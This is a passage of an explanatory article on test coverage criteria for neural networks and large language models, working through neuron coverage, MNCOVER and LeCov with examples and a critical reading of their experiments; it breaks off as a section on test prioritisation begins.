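# Test coverage for large language models: covering neurons, attention and features, or covering tasks and threats

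## What test coverage measures, and what a transformer changes

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have used it for decades on ordinary software, usually to measure how much of the code the tests ran. If a tool reports 85 per cent of the lines, for example, the programmer looks at the other 15 per cent. Since 2017 researchers have tried to build a similar measure for neural networks, at first mostly for those that classify images and later for large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Nobody writes an LLM's behaviour line by line as code, so researchers must first decide what a coverage figure should count.

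A test suite is a set of inputs for testing a system, together with a way of judging the outputs. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a test suite is good enough, often by requiring a certain level of coverage. Coverage items are the things to exercise, and coverage is the share of them that the suite exercises. The items can be inside the model, such as its neurons (internal coverage), or outside it, such as the tasks it should perform or the kinds of harm it might do (external coverage).

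### Lines and branches

The ten-line function below works out the price of sending a parcel. It has two faults: line 3 should have `>= 10`, and line 9 should subtract the discount.

```
 1  def fee(weight, express, member):
 2      price = 4
 3      if weight > 10:
 4          price = price + 6
 5      if express:
 6          price = price * 2
 7      if member:
 8          discount = 3
 9          price = price + discount
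10      return price
```

Suppose the first test is a light parcel that a non-member sends by ordinary post, `fee(2, False, False)`. It runs lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, counting the definition in line 1, so line coverage is 60 per cent. It returns the right price, 4. A second test, for a heavy express parcel, `fee(20, True, False)`, also returns the right price, 20, and adds lines 4 and 6, which raises coverage to 80 per cent. Line 9 is wrong, but these tests can't reveal the error because neither runs that line. A third test, `fee(2, False, True)`, runs lines 8 and 9, raises coverage to 100 per cent and returns 7 where the right price is 1.

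Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions. Each of the three `if` conditions can be true or false, which makes six branches. The single test `fee(20, True, True)` runs all ten lines but takes only three of the six branches, so it leaves parcels that are light, slow or sent by a non-member untested. The three earlier tests take all six branches but still miss the fault in line 3, because none of their parcels weighs exactly 10.

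Tests cannot find a fault in a line of code that they never run, so low coverage is a reason to write more tests. High coverage removes that reason, but even full coverage does not show that a program is correct. Industry practice relies on coverage more heavily than this. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes high coverage as a common indicator of software quality and cites a European standard for space software, ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100 per cent statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

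In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) use Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition of a coverage criterion as a rule, or set of rules, that imposes test requirements on a test set. They argue that coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that a tester can tell when to stop. Line coverage meets all three conditions, which is part of what makes it usable, but some coverage criteria for neural networks do not.

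### From lines to neurons

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought test coverage to neural networks. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the Python code that runs it is much the same whatever those weights are. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Code coverage reached 100 per cent for every network, so it could not show what remained untested.

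They counted neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron combines numbers from the preceding layer and passes the result through a fixed function. It counts as covered once a test input pushes its output above a set threshold. The same ten inputs stayed below 34 per cent on this measure, called neuron coverage (NC).

Random testing will almost never find a software bug that appears only when a program receives the value `0xdeadbeef`. Similarly, a network that tells cars from faces might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it might mistake a red-nosed clown for a car. Ordinary test photographs rarely contain red noses, so they would rarely reveal the error. The example is a little awkward for neuron coverage, though, because that metric counts neurons one at a time. A red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons without ever producing the combination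 that causes the error.

DeepXplore also generated tests. It took an image and computed how a small change to each pixel would alter the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. It then changed the image to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a previously inactive neuron. It treated disagreement as a sign of error, so testers did not have to label images by hand. The method found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network steered into the guard rail after the road scene was slightly darkened.

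In one run on images of handwritten digits, adding coverage to the search objective raised neuron coverage only from 69.4 to 70.6 per cent. The generated images differed more from their originals on average, and the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues interpret this as a gain in variety, with fewer repeats of the same underlying mistake. They may be right, but the experiment measured variety by distance in pixels and did not count distinct mistakes.

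### The classic criteria

Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the test inputs, $\phi(x,n)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the threshold. Then

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \phi(x,n)>t\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs, but its text and experiments make clear that one is enough.)

Ma and colleagues found this too coarse and proposed five further criteria. For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest output of each neuron. The range between them is then cut into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$, and each section becomes a coverage item:

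$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i:\ \phi(x,n)\in S^n_i\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{k\times|N|}$$

The other four of their criteria, and two from later work, need no more than a sentence each:

- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) gives each neuron two items, an output above its training maximum and an output below its training minimum, and reports the share of these that the tests reach.
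- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of neurons that exceed their training maximum on at least one test.
- Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers, that the tests produce.
- TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) groups a layer's outputs into clusters, starting a new cluster whenever an output lies further than a set distance from the existing ones, and counts the clusters.
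- Neural coverage (NLC) measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how strongly its neurons vary together, by averaging the absolute entries of the layer's covariance matrix and adding up the layers.

Suppose we calculate coverage for one layer of four neurons using three test inputs, and each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
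|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Neuron B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neuron C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Neuron D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Neurons A, C and D each exceed the threshold of 0.5 at least once and B never does, so NC is 3/4, or 75 per cent. For KMNC with k = 4, the sections run from 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. Neuron A's values fall in three of them, B's in two and C's in two. Neuron D's fall in only one, since 0.0 and 0.1 share a section and 1.2 is outside the training range. KMNC is therefore 8/16, or 50 per cent.

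The value 1.2 does count for the boundary criteria, so NBC is 1/8 and SNAC is 1/4. The most active neuron is C on the first two inputs and D on the third, so with k = 1, TKNC is 2/4 and TKNP is 2.

NC varies considerably with the threshold. The same three inputs give an NC of 100 per cent at a threshold of 0.25 and 50 per cent at 0.85. KMNC is also sensitive to differences that don't affect NC. For example, removing input 2 leaves NC at 75 per cent but lowers KMNC to 6/16.

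Finer division can make the score little more than a count of the tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through two large image networks and counted 4,999 top-1 patterns on each, so nearly every photograph had its own pattern. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists TKNP, TFC and NLC among the criteria without a well-defined upper limit, so none of the three yields a percentage.

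Another defect of NLC is that adding tests can lower the score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite can hardly be worse. NLC's designers had proposed keeping a test only if it raises the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The score ends at 62.5 if the fives come first and stays at 100 if the tens come first. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order of the tests could lower NLC by up to 10.42 per cent.

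### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers soon disagreed about whether a higher coverage score means better testing. The case in favour rested largely on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 of them to the 10,000 ordinary test images of a digit classifier. KMNC, with 10,000 sections per neuron, rose from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent, and NBC rose from 9.1 to 16.2 per cent. They took this as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. The comparison is weak, because the enlarged suite was twice the size of the original and adding tests can never lower these scores. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) challenged the inference on different grounds. Its preliminary study found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided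 space that such criteria define, while natural images were very sparse. On that reading, earlier tools had found faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, and the high coverage was incidental.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* They added a term that rewards higher NC to existing adversarial attack algorithms. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, had less natural inputs and produced more skewed predictions. Because the experimenters raised coverage deliberately, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts work by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided generator and found that the networks' quality did not improve as coverage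 rose. Guo and colleagues connect a dip in publications in 2021 with this scepticism, and date a revival from 2022, with new criteria meant to address it. Part of the objection concerns a more basic question, whether an inactive neuron resembles an unexecuted line of code at all.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of this work concerned networks that take one image, pass it once through their layers and return one label. Modern language models are transformers, which differ in ways that affect how to count coverage.

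A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list, which changes as it passes through the model, is the token's hidden state. There is one hidden state for every token at every layer. The model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block updates the hidden states in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward network. In the notation of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, with $h_i$ for the hidden state that enters block $i$,

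$$h'_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_i),\qquad h_{i+1} = h'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_i)$$

MLP, for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward part. Both steps add to the hidden state and do not replace it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each block contains several parallel attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the values. In a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase, for instance, a head might move information from "trophy" to "it". The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and its units are the closest thing a transformer has to the neurons of older networks.

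After the last block, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It chooses one, appends it to the text and runs again, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 steps. These models are decoders, and a mask stops each token from drawing on later tokens. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also studies encoders such as BERT, which turn a whole text into an internal representation and do not write a continuation.

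### Choices for anyone measuring coverage

The classic definitions don't specify which numbers in a transformer count as neurons. Under Ren and colleagues' general definition of neuron coverage, a tester divides the network into units, applies a function to each unit's values and adds up the results. The measurement therefore depends on the choice of units, which could be the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the feed-forward layers, the hidden states or the attention weights. Zhou and colleagues measured attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Because typical activations differ so much in size between models, they also had to choose a different NC threshold for each of their four models, from 0.1 for the smallest, OPT-125M, to 50 for the largest, Gemma-2-27B-it. An NC of 40 per cent on one model is therefore not comparable with 40 per cent on another. Criteria that need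 each neuron's range over the training data, such as KMNC, also require a lot of computation.

A transformer computes a value for each neuron at every token, so a 200-token prompt produces 200 values per neuron, whereas an image classifier produces one per input. If a neuron counts as covered when it passes the threshold at any token, a long prompt has many more chances to cover it than a short one, and a tester could raise coverage by padding the prompts. Zhou and colleagues used the last token of the prompt as their reference point. Its hidden state can carry information from the whole prompt because each token can draw on everything before it.

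Measuring there means measuring before the model has written anything, so the score depends on the test prompts and not on the answers. But signs of harm may appear only later, because a harmful answer can open with "Sure, here's" and several innocuous words. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured at successive tokens of the answer. Coverage measured during generation can vary between runs on the same prompts, because models often choose the next token partly at random and so can produce different answers.

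The hardest choice is what to count as a fault. A digit classifier that reads a 7 as a 1 is wrong, and a label is enough to show it. DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks instead of labels, but this method does not carry over easily to language models, since two models can respond to a request for a poem or a summary quite differently and both do it well. Without an agreed definition of a fault, nobody can check whether a coverage criterion helps to find faults. Zhou and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks as faults, meaning cases where a prompt gets a model to give an answer that it was trained to refuse. That makes the experiment possible but narrows it, because a criterion that responds to jailbreak prompts might not help at all in finding invented citations or bad arithmetic.

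## MNCOVER: coverage of attention in earlier language models

Faults are easier to define when a language model returns a label, as a sentiment classifier does when it marks a sentence positive, negative or neutral. Mask Neuron Coverage (MNCOVER), an early coverage criterion for transformers, was designed for such classifiers. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) used it mainly to shrink test suites produced by another method, CheckList.

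### CheckList's grid

CheckList is a black-box method, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Beyond Accuracy* because a single accuracy score can hide systematic mistakes. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, names, synonyms or the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point and say testers should extend the list for their own task.

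The columns of the grid are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor", which the model should label positive or neutral. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after a change that should not affect it, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the message should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

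Testers can write these sentences in bulk with templates. Each slot in "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." has its own list of words, and the software produces every combination, so five entries per list would give 125 sentences. The result for each test is a failure rate, the share of sentences the model gets wrong.

The method found serious problems in models with good benchmark scores. BERT misread 84.8 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", although it was right on 91.5 per cent of the negated sentences in its ordinary validation data. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people to test a model for two hours. Those who had the list of capabilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

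CheckList is a form of external coverage, since a tester can see which cells of the grid are still empty. But it has no rule for how many sentences a cell needs, and a template can produce hundreds that differ very little. MNCOVER was meant to identify these near-duplicates by looking inside the model.

### The items that MNCOVER counts

Sekhon and colleagues give an example with four test sentences about air travel. The first is "I liked the cabin crew". The filter drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" because they produce the same pattern of attention activations as the first. It keeps "The customer service was exceptional".

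The criterion extends k-multisection neuron coverage, whose sections Sekhon and colleagues call bins, to two sets of numbers in a transformer:

- At the word level, it takes every number in the hidden state of every token position, at every layer.
- At the attention level, it takes every attention weight, for each pair of positions in each head and layer.

Each bin is a coverage item. For inputs of up to 128 tokens, BERT has 128 × 768 × 13 word-level numbers, or about 1.28 million (the paper prints 0.1 million, apparently by mistake), and 128 × 128 × 12 × 12 attention weights, or about 2.36 million. With ten bins each, there are more than 36 million coverage items.

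Write $n_W(T)$ and $n_A(T)$ for the number of word-level and attention-level bins that a test suite $T$ covers, and $W$ and $A$ for the total numbers of each. Without a mask, the score is

$$\mathrm{COVER}(T)=\frac{n_W(T)+\lambda\,n_A(T)}{W+\lambda A}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much attention counts relative to words. MNCOVER adds two masks, which are tables of zeros and ones. $M_W$ has an entry for each word in the vocabulary and $M_A$ has an entry for each pair of words. For a single input $x$, the masked counts are

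$$m_W(x)=\sum_{l,t,d,b} M_W(x_t)\,\phi_w(h^{lb}_{td},x),\qquad m_A(x)=\sum_{l,k,i,j,b} M_A(x_i,x_j)\,\phi_a(\alpha^{lkb}_{ij},x)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $k$ the head, $b$ the bin and $d$ a place in the hidden state, while $t$, $i$ and $j$ are token positions. Each $\phi$ is 1 if the value falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. For a whole suite, each bin counts once, however many tests reach it:

$$\mathrm{MNCOVER}(T)=\frac{m_W(T)+\lambda\,m_A(T)}{W+\lambda A}$$

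Suppose a toy model has 100 word-level bins and 200 attention-level bins, and one sentence reaches 12 word-level bins and 18 attention-level bins. With $\lambda=1$, COVER is 30/300, or 10 per cent. If 15 of the 30 reached bins involve only words and pairs that the masks discard, MNCOVER is 15/300, or 5 per cent. A second sentence that reaches only bins already counted leaves the score at 5 per cent, so the filter removes that sentence.

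Coverage in this scheme depends on word position and sentence length. Adding a word at the start of a sentence moves every later word to a new position, where it can cover new items even if the meaning has hardly changed. Unless padding counts, a suite of ten-token sentences can use only 10 of the 128 positions and 100 of the 16,384 pairs, so its score will be low however well the tester chose the sentences.

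### Learning the masks

Sekhon and colleagues use masking because tracking millions of values takes a lot of computation and many of those values have little to do with the task. They try to count only the words and combinations of words that affect the model's predictions.

To find these, they insert a small trainable layer between the model's word embeddings, which are its initial lists of numbers for each token, and the rest of the network. The original model's weights stay fixed. The new layer assigns each word, and each pair of words, a probability of being kept, and then draws a zero or a one at random with that probability. It adds information to each word's embedding from the words paired with it, sets the embeddings of discarded words to zero and passes the result to the model. Training adjusts the probabilities to minimise

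$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\beta_s\lVert M_A\rVert_1+\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(M_W)+\beta_g\,\mathrm{KL}(M_A)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's original prediction and its prediction with the new layer, so it penalises masks that change the prediction. The second favours fewer word pairs. The KL terms pull each mask probability towards one half, so it moves from there only where the other terms push it away. Sekhon and colleagues set all three $\beta$ values to 0.001.

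With the layer in place, BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained differently) gave their original answers on 97.4 to 99.8 per cent of test examples. The masks therefore preserve the models' ordinary behaviour, but a mask that learns which words usually matter could leave out words that cause faults. For example, an invariance test looks for words that should not affect the answer but sometimes do, such as the name of a country.

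### Filtering the suites

In the main experiment, Sekhon and colleagues generated 1,500 CheckList tests for each of 23 kinds of sentiment test and ran them on BERT and RoBERTa, both trained to classify film reviews. They went through the tests one at a time, dropped any that raised coverage by less than a set threshold, and repeated this for ten thresholds. A smaller experiment used 200 tests for each of nine kinds, with BERT classifying whether two questions meant the same thing.

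The abstract reports that filtering made the suites more than 60 per cent smaller on average "while retaining failing tests". The comparison was with the failure rate of the full, unfiltered suite, and with that of a suite filtered by COVER. There was no random filter. The headline gains also take the best of the ten thresholds for each kind of test, whereas the average over all ten is much less impressive:

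| Model and task | Tests removed | Change in failure rate, best threshold | Change in failure rate, mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 63.6% | +13.8 points | +1.6 points |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 63.0% | +7.3 points | −1.9 points |
| BERT, question pairs | 88.9% | +6.2 points | −0.3 points |

One threshold can produce most of the gain, as it did in the tests that change people's names. BERT failed 5.14 per cent of the full suite. After filtering, its mean failure rate across the ten thresholds was 16.86 per cent, but the best threshold gave 100 per cent and the other nine averaged only 7.6 per cent. The 100 per cent probably came from a suite with very few tests left.

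A random filter would also show a gain by this measure, because the best of ten small random samples is likely to have a higher failure rate than the full suite. On average, though, a random sample has the same failure rate as the full suite, so the last column is a rough comparison with random filtering. It shows a small gain in one setting and small losses in the other two. For RoBERTa, the mean failure rate fell for 16 of the 23 kinds of test.

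The claim about retaining failing tests is also weaker than it sounds, because a stable failure rate in a much smaller suite means fewer failures. Suppose 150 of 1,500 tests fail. If a filter removes 64 per cent of the tests and raises the failure rate from 10 to 11.6 per cent, about 63 failing tests remain. Losing the other 87 would not matter if they exposed the same mistakes as the remaining 63, but Sekhon and colleagues did not count distinct mistakes. The filter removed every failing test in one case, where the tests changed the same place name in both questions of a pair. BERT failed 5 per cent of these tests in the full suite and none of the filtered ones at any threshold.

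The masks made little difference. COVER, which has no masks, removed almost the same share of tests as MNCOVER in all three settings, and its gains at the best threshold were within 0.7 points of MNCOVER's. So most of the reduction came from binning the activations.

### Choosing new examples

Sekhon and colleagues also used MNCOVER to guide input generation. They altered sentences from the training data and kept a new sentence only if it raised coverage enough to meet a threshold. Filtering reached a given level of coverage with fewer sentences than unfiltered generation, as expected of a method that selects sentences for raising coverage. Depending on the threshold, the filter removed between 28.8 and 97.2 per cent of the sentences on average, according to the figure caption. The main text gives the complementary percentages, which seem to be the shares kept. The experiment did not measure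 whether filtering also found more faults.

The last experiment was on data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples before retraining a model. One version of BERT received copies selected using MNCOVER, and a baseline version received the same number selected at random.

| | No added examples | Random choice | MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on film reviews | 90.22% | 90.45% | 90.41% |
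| Accuracy on question pairs | 90.91% | 90.96% | 91.03% |

Random choice did slightly better than MNCOVER on film reviews and slightly worse on question pairs. Both differences were less than a tenth of a percentage point and could easily come from chance variation between training runs, so there is little sign here that coverage helped.

### A smaller suite and an adequate one

In their survey, Guo and colleagues treat judging a test suite's adequacy and optimising the suite as separate uses of coverage. Optimisation includes choosing which tests to run first and removing some altogether, usually because labelling the right answers is expensive. Sekhon and colleagues' filtering experiment is an example of optimisation. A filter only has to identify tests that add something to those already kept, whereas an adequacy criterion has to show whether the whole suite leaves something important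 untested.

A coverage filter cannot add a kind of test that was missing from the original suite. In the parcel function, for example, three tests with light, ordinary parcels from non-members, weighing 2, 3 and 4, all run the same lines, so a filter can reduce them to one. The smaller suite runs faster, but it still never reaches the faulty discount on line 9.

Filtering can also make a suite worse. The function's other fault affects only parcels that weigh exactly 10. The test `fee(10, False, False)` exposes it but takes the same branches as `fee(2, False, False)`, so a coverage filter that has already kept the second test will throw out the first. The same could happen with a transformer if two sentences fall in the same bins but the model gets only one wrong.

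To judge whether a test suite is adequate, a tester would also need to know what score is high enough. Sekhon and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they use MNCOVER to compare benchmarks. They measured three rounds of tests from Dynabench, a project in which people write examples meant to fool a model, on a large version of RoBERTa. The rounds scored 0.175, 0.179 and 0.181 separately, and 0.185 together. Much of the network may still be unexplored, as the researchers suggest, but short inputs would also keep the score low, and the experiment does not connect the uncovered 81.5 per cent with faults. The project's poster, *Generalizing Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Sekhon, Dwyer and colleagues, 2022), claims that combining internal and black-box methods "enables comprehensive testing", but the experiments support the narrower claim that MNCOVER can shrink a test suite.

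### Use since 2022

MNCOVER seems to have had little influence on the testing of models that generate text. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed new attention criteria for such models but did not include MNCOVER among their baselines. Ren and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first, to their knowledge, to explore traditional neuron coverage criteria on transformer language models. They neither test nor cite MNCOVER, although they worked with BERT, as MNCOVER's team did. MNCOVER's public code has also attracted little attention. Its catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *MNCOVER*, shows no changes after May 2022 and, as of January 2025, three stars and no forks.

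Applying MNCOVER to a modern chatbot would require considerable changes. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the input length. At 4,096 tokens, even a model with BERT's 144 heads would have about 2.4 billion weights to track, 1,024 times as many as at 128 tokens. The mask for word pairs is also large, with 900 million entries for a vocabulary of 30,000. Training the masks also requires the model to give a single label for the masked version to reproduce, but a chatbot produces a long series of tokens.

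## LeCov: nine criteria for models that generate text

A chatbot computes new activations for every token it writes, so a single test produces a series of them. Xie and colleagues designed LeCov for such models and released it in August 2024. It has nine coverage criteria: four for attention heads, three for feed-forward neurons and two for the model's uncertainty about its output. The researchers used the criteria to choose which tests to run first and to guide the search for new ones.

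The experiments used three open models from 2023: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, and Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained further on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The test prompts came from four public datasets. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception, TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for facts, and RealToxicityPrompts gives sentence openings that a model might continue offensively. The faults were therefore false or toxic answers.

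### Attention heads

MNCOVER tracks a weight for every pair of tokens in every head. LeCov takes the vector that a head outputs and reduces it to a single number, so longer prompts don't add coverage items. Its four attention criteria differ only in how they summarise the vector:

- k-multisection mean attention coverage (KMAC) uses the average of the numbers in the vector.
- KVAC uses their variance, which measures how widely they spread around the average.
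- KSAC uses their skewness, which is positive if the longer tail lies above the average and negative if it lies below.
- KKAC uses their kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme numbers account for much of the spread.

As in k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides the range of each summary into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With $A$ for the set of heads, $v_a(x)$ for the output of head $a$ on input $x$, and $S^a_1,\dots,S^a_k$ for the sections,

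$$\mathrm{KMAC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}|\{i:\ \mathrm{mean}(v_a(x))\in S^a_i\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{k\times|A|}$$

Take one head whose mean can range from −1 to 1, with five sections of width 0.4. Three prompts produce these outputs:

| | Output of the head | Mean | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 | 4 |
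| Prompt 3 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.0 | 3 |

The prompts reach two of the five sections, so KMAC is 40 per cent for this head. Prompts 1 and 3 fall in the same section although their outputs look different. Their variances are 0.045 and 0.145, so KVAC could separate them if its sections were narrow enough.

The result depends on where the range begins and ends. For image classifiers, Ma and colleagues took these limits from the training data. Few people outside Meta could do that for LLaMA 2, because Meta has not published the training data. Running trillions of tokens through the model again would also be very expensive. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of profiling intractable for language models.

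A tester must therefore estimate the limits from a smaller sample of text, and one unusual passage can change the score. If the sample in the example contained a passage with a mean of 3, the range would run from −1 to 3 and each section would be 0.8 wide. All three prompts would then fall in the second section, and KMAC would drop from 40 to 20 per cent with no change to the model or the tests. Taking the limits from the test suite itself would be worse, because adding an extreme test could lower coverage, and Kim and colleagues argue that a larger suite should never score lower.

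The skewness of a head's output also has no clear meaning. None of the four summaries depends on the order of the numbers, so (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same four summaries. The next step in the network multiplies each position by different weights, so it can produce very different results from the two.

More seriously, an engineer could rotate the output of a head and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read it. The model would give the same answers, but the summaries would change. For example, rotating the output (3, 1) clockwise by 45 degrees gives about (2.8, −1.4), and the mean falls from 2 to 0.7. KMAC and KSAC thus depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They might still help to find faults, but only experiments can show whether they do.

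### Neurons over time

LeCov's neuron criteria treat each generated token as a time step. Write $\phi(x,n,t)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ at step $t$ on input $x$, and $h$ for the threshold above which a neuron counts as hyperactive. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) requires a neuron to pass the threshold once:

$$\mathrm{IHNC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \phi(x,n,t)>h\ \text{for at least one } x\in T \text{ and one } t\}|}{|N|}$$

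Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) requires it to do so at more than $r$ steps of the same test:

$$\mathrm{FHNC}(T,r)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ |\{t:\phi(x,n,t)>h\}|>r\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The third criterion, instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC), counts neurons that rank among the k most active at one step or more.

Suppose a neuron's activations over six steps are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron is hyperactive three times, so it counts toward IHNC, and also toward FHNC if $r$ is 2. With the same $r$, a neuron that passes the threshold once counts toward IHNC only.

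Similar criteria existed before LeCov, which applies the general idea to text generation. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes FalsifyAI, a 2023 method for networks that control machines, which includes instant neuron coverage and instant top-k neuron coverage. Its timed neuron coverage requires a neuron to stay active throughout a set period. The neuron in the example passes FHNC but would fail this requirement even if the period were only two steps. TESTRNN, a 2022 method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, counts components whose values change by more than a set amount between neighbouring steps.

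Longer answers can raise these scores, just as longer prompts can. If a neuron has a 1 per cent chance of passing the threshold at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of being covered is $1-0.99^{L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. That is 18 per cent for 20 tokens and 95 per cent for 300. Real activations are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Longer answers can also raise FHNC unless $r$ grows with the length.

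### Uncertainty

The last two criteria divide the range of an uncertainty measure into sections. KMEC uses entropy. If $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ as the next token, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one next token has probability 1, and 1 bit when two tokens each have probability 0.5. KMLC uses likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the text it produces.

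Anyone who can see the output probabilities can compute KMEC and KMLC without access to neurons or attention heads, so they aren't really measures of internal coverage. A suite scores well on either one only if its answers range from very certain to very uncertain, whereas testers usually use uncertainty to run the tests with the least certain answers first.

### Coverage as categories are added

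In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues measured coverage for tests from one, two, three and then all label categories. On LLaMA2-7B with TruthfulQA, whose questions fall into 38 categories, IHNC rose from 90.8 per cent for one category to 99.6 per cent for all of them. KMAC rose from 8.0 to 9.4 per cent. The results for Vicuna on the same dataset show how much the criteria differ:

| | Two categories | Three categories | All categories |
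|---|---|---|---|
| KMAC | 7.2% | 9.1% | 14.2% |
| KVAC | 6.2% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| KKAC | 26.6% | 29.0% | 35.4% |
| KSAC | 12.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| IHNC | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| ITNC | 24.8% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| FHNC | 68.8% | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| KMEC | 69.0% | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| KMLC | 35.1% | 36.3% | 46.3% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the criteria can approximate the range of functions a model uses. Their comparison has the same weakness as Ma and colleagues' comparison with added adversarial examples, because a larger suite tends to score higher whatever it contains. The table of results gives the number of categories but not the number of questions. A fairer test would compare two suites with the same number of questions, one on a single topic and the other on many.

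An IHNC near 100 per cent gives a tester little guidance. A tester who had tried only one category on LLaMA2-7B would see a score of 91 per cent and might think the work almost finished, even though 37 categories remained untested. On Vicuna, adding a third category left IHNC unchanged at 93.3 per cent. A higher threshold would lower the score, but Xie and colleagues offer no independent way to choose the threshold.

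KMAC has the opposite problem. All the questions together cover 9.4 per cent of its sections on LLaMA2-7B, and a tester can't tell whether the rest represent missing tests or values that no sensible prompt would produce. The score could therefore be poor or close to the highest possible. Programmers face a milder form of this problem when a branch of code can never run, but they can read the code to find out why. A tester has no comparable way to inspect an empty section of a head's mean.

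On LLaMA2-7B, ITNC is 18.8 per cent for one category and 32.1 per cent for all of them, so it can either rise or fall. That makes it more useful for comparing two test suites, though it doesn't establish what level of coverage is adequate.

### Choosing which tests to run first

In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues ordered the tests by their criteria, at random and by three established methods, then compared the first 5, 10 and 15 per cent of each ordering.

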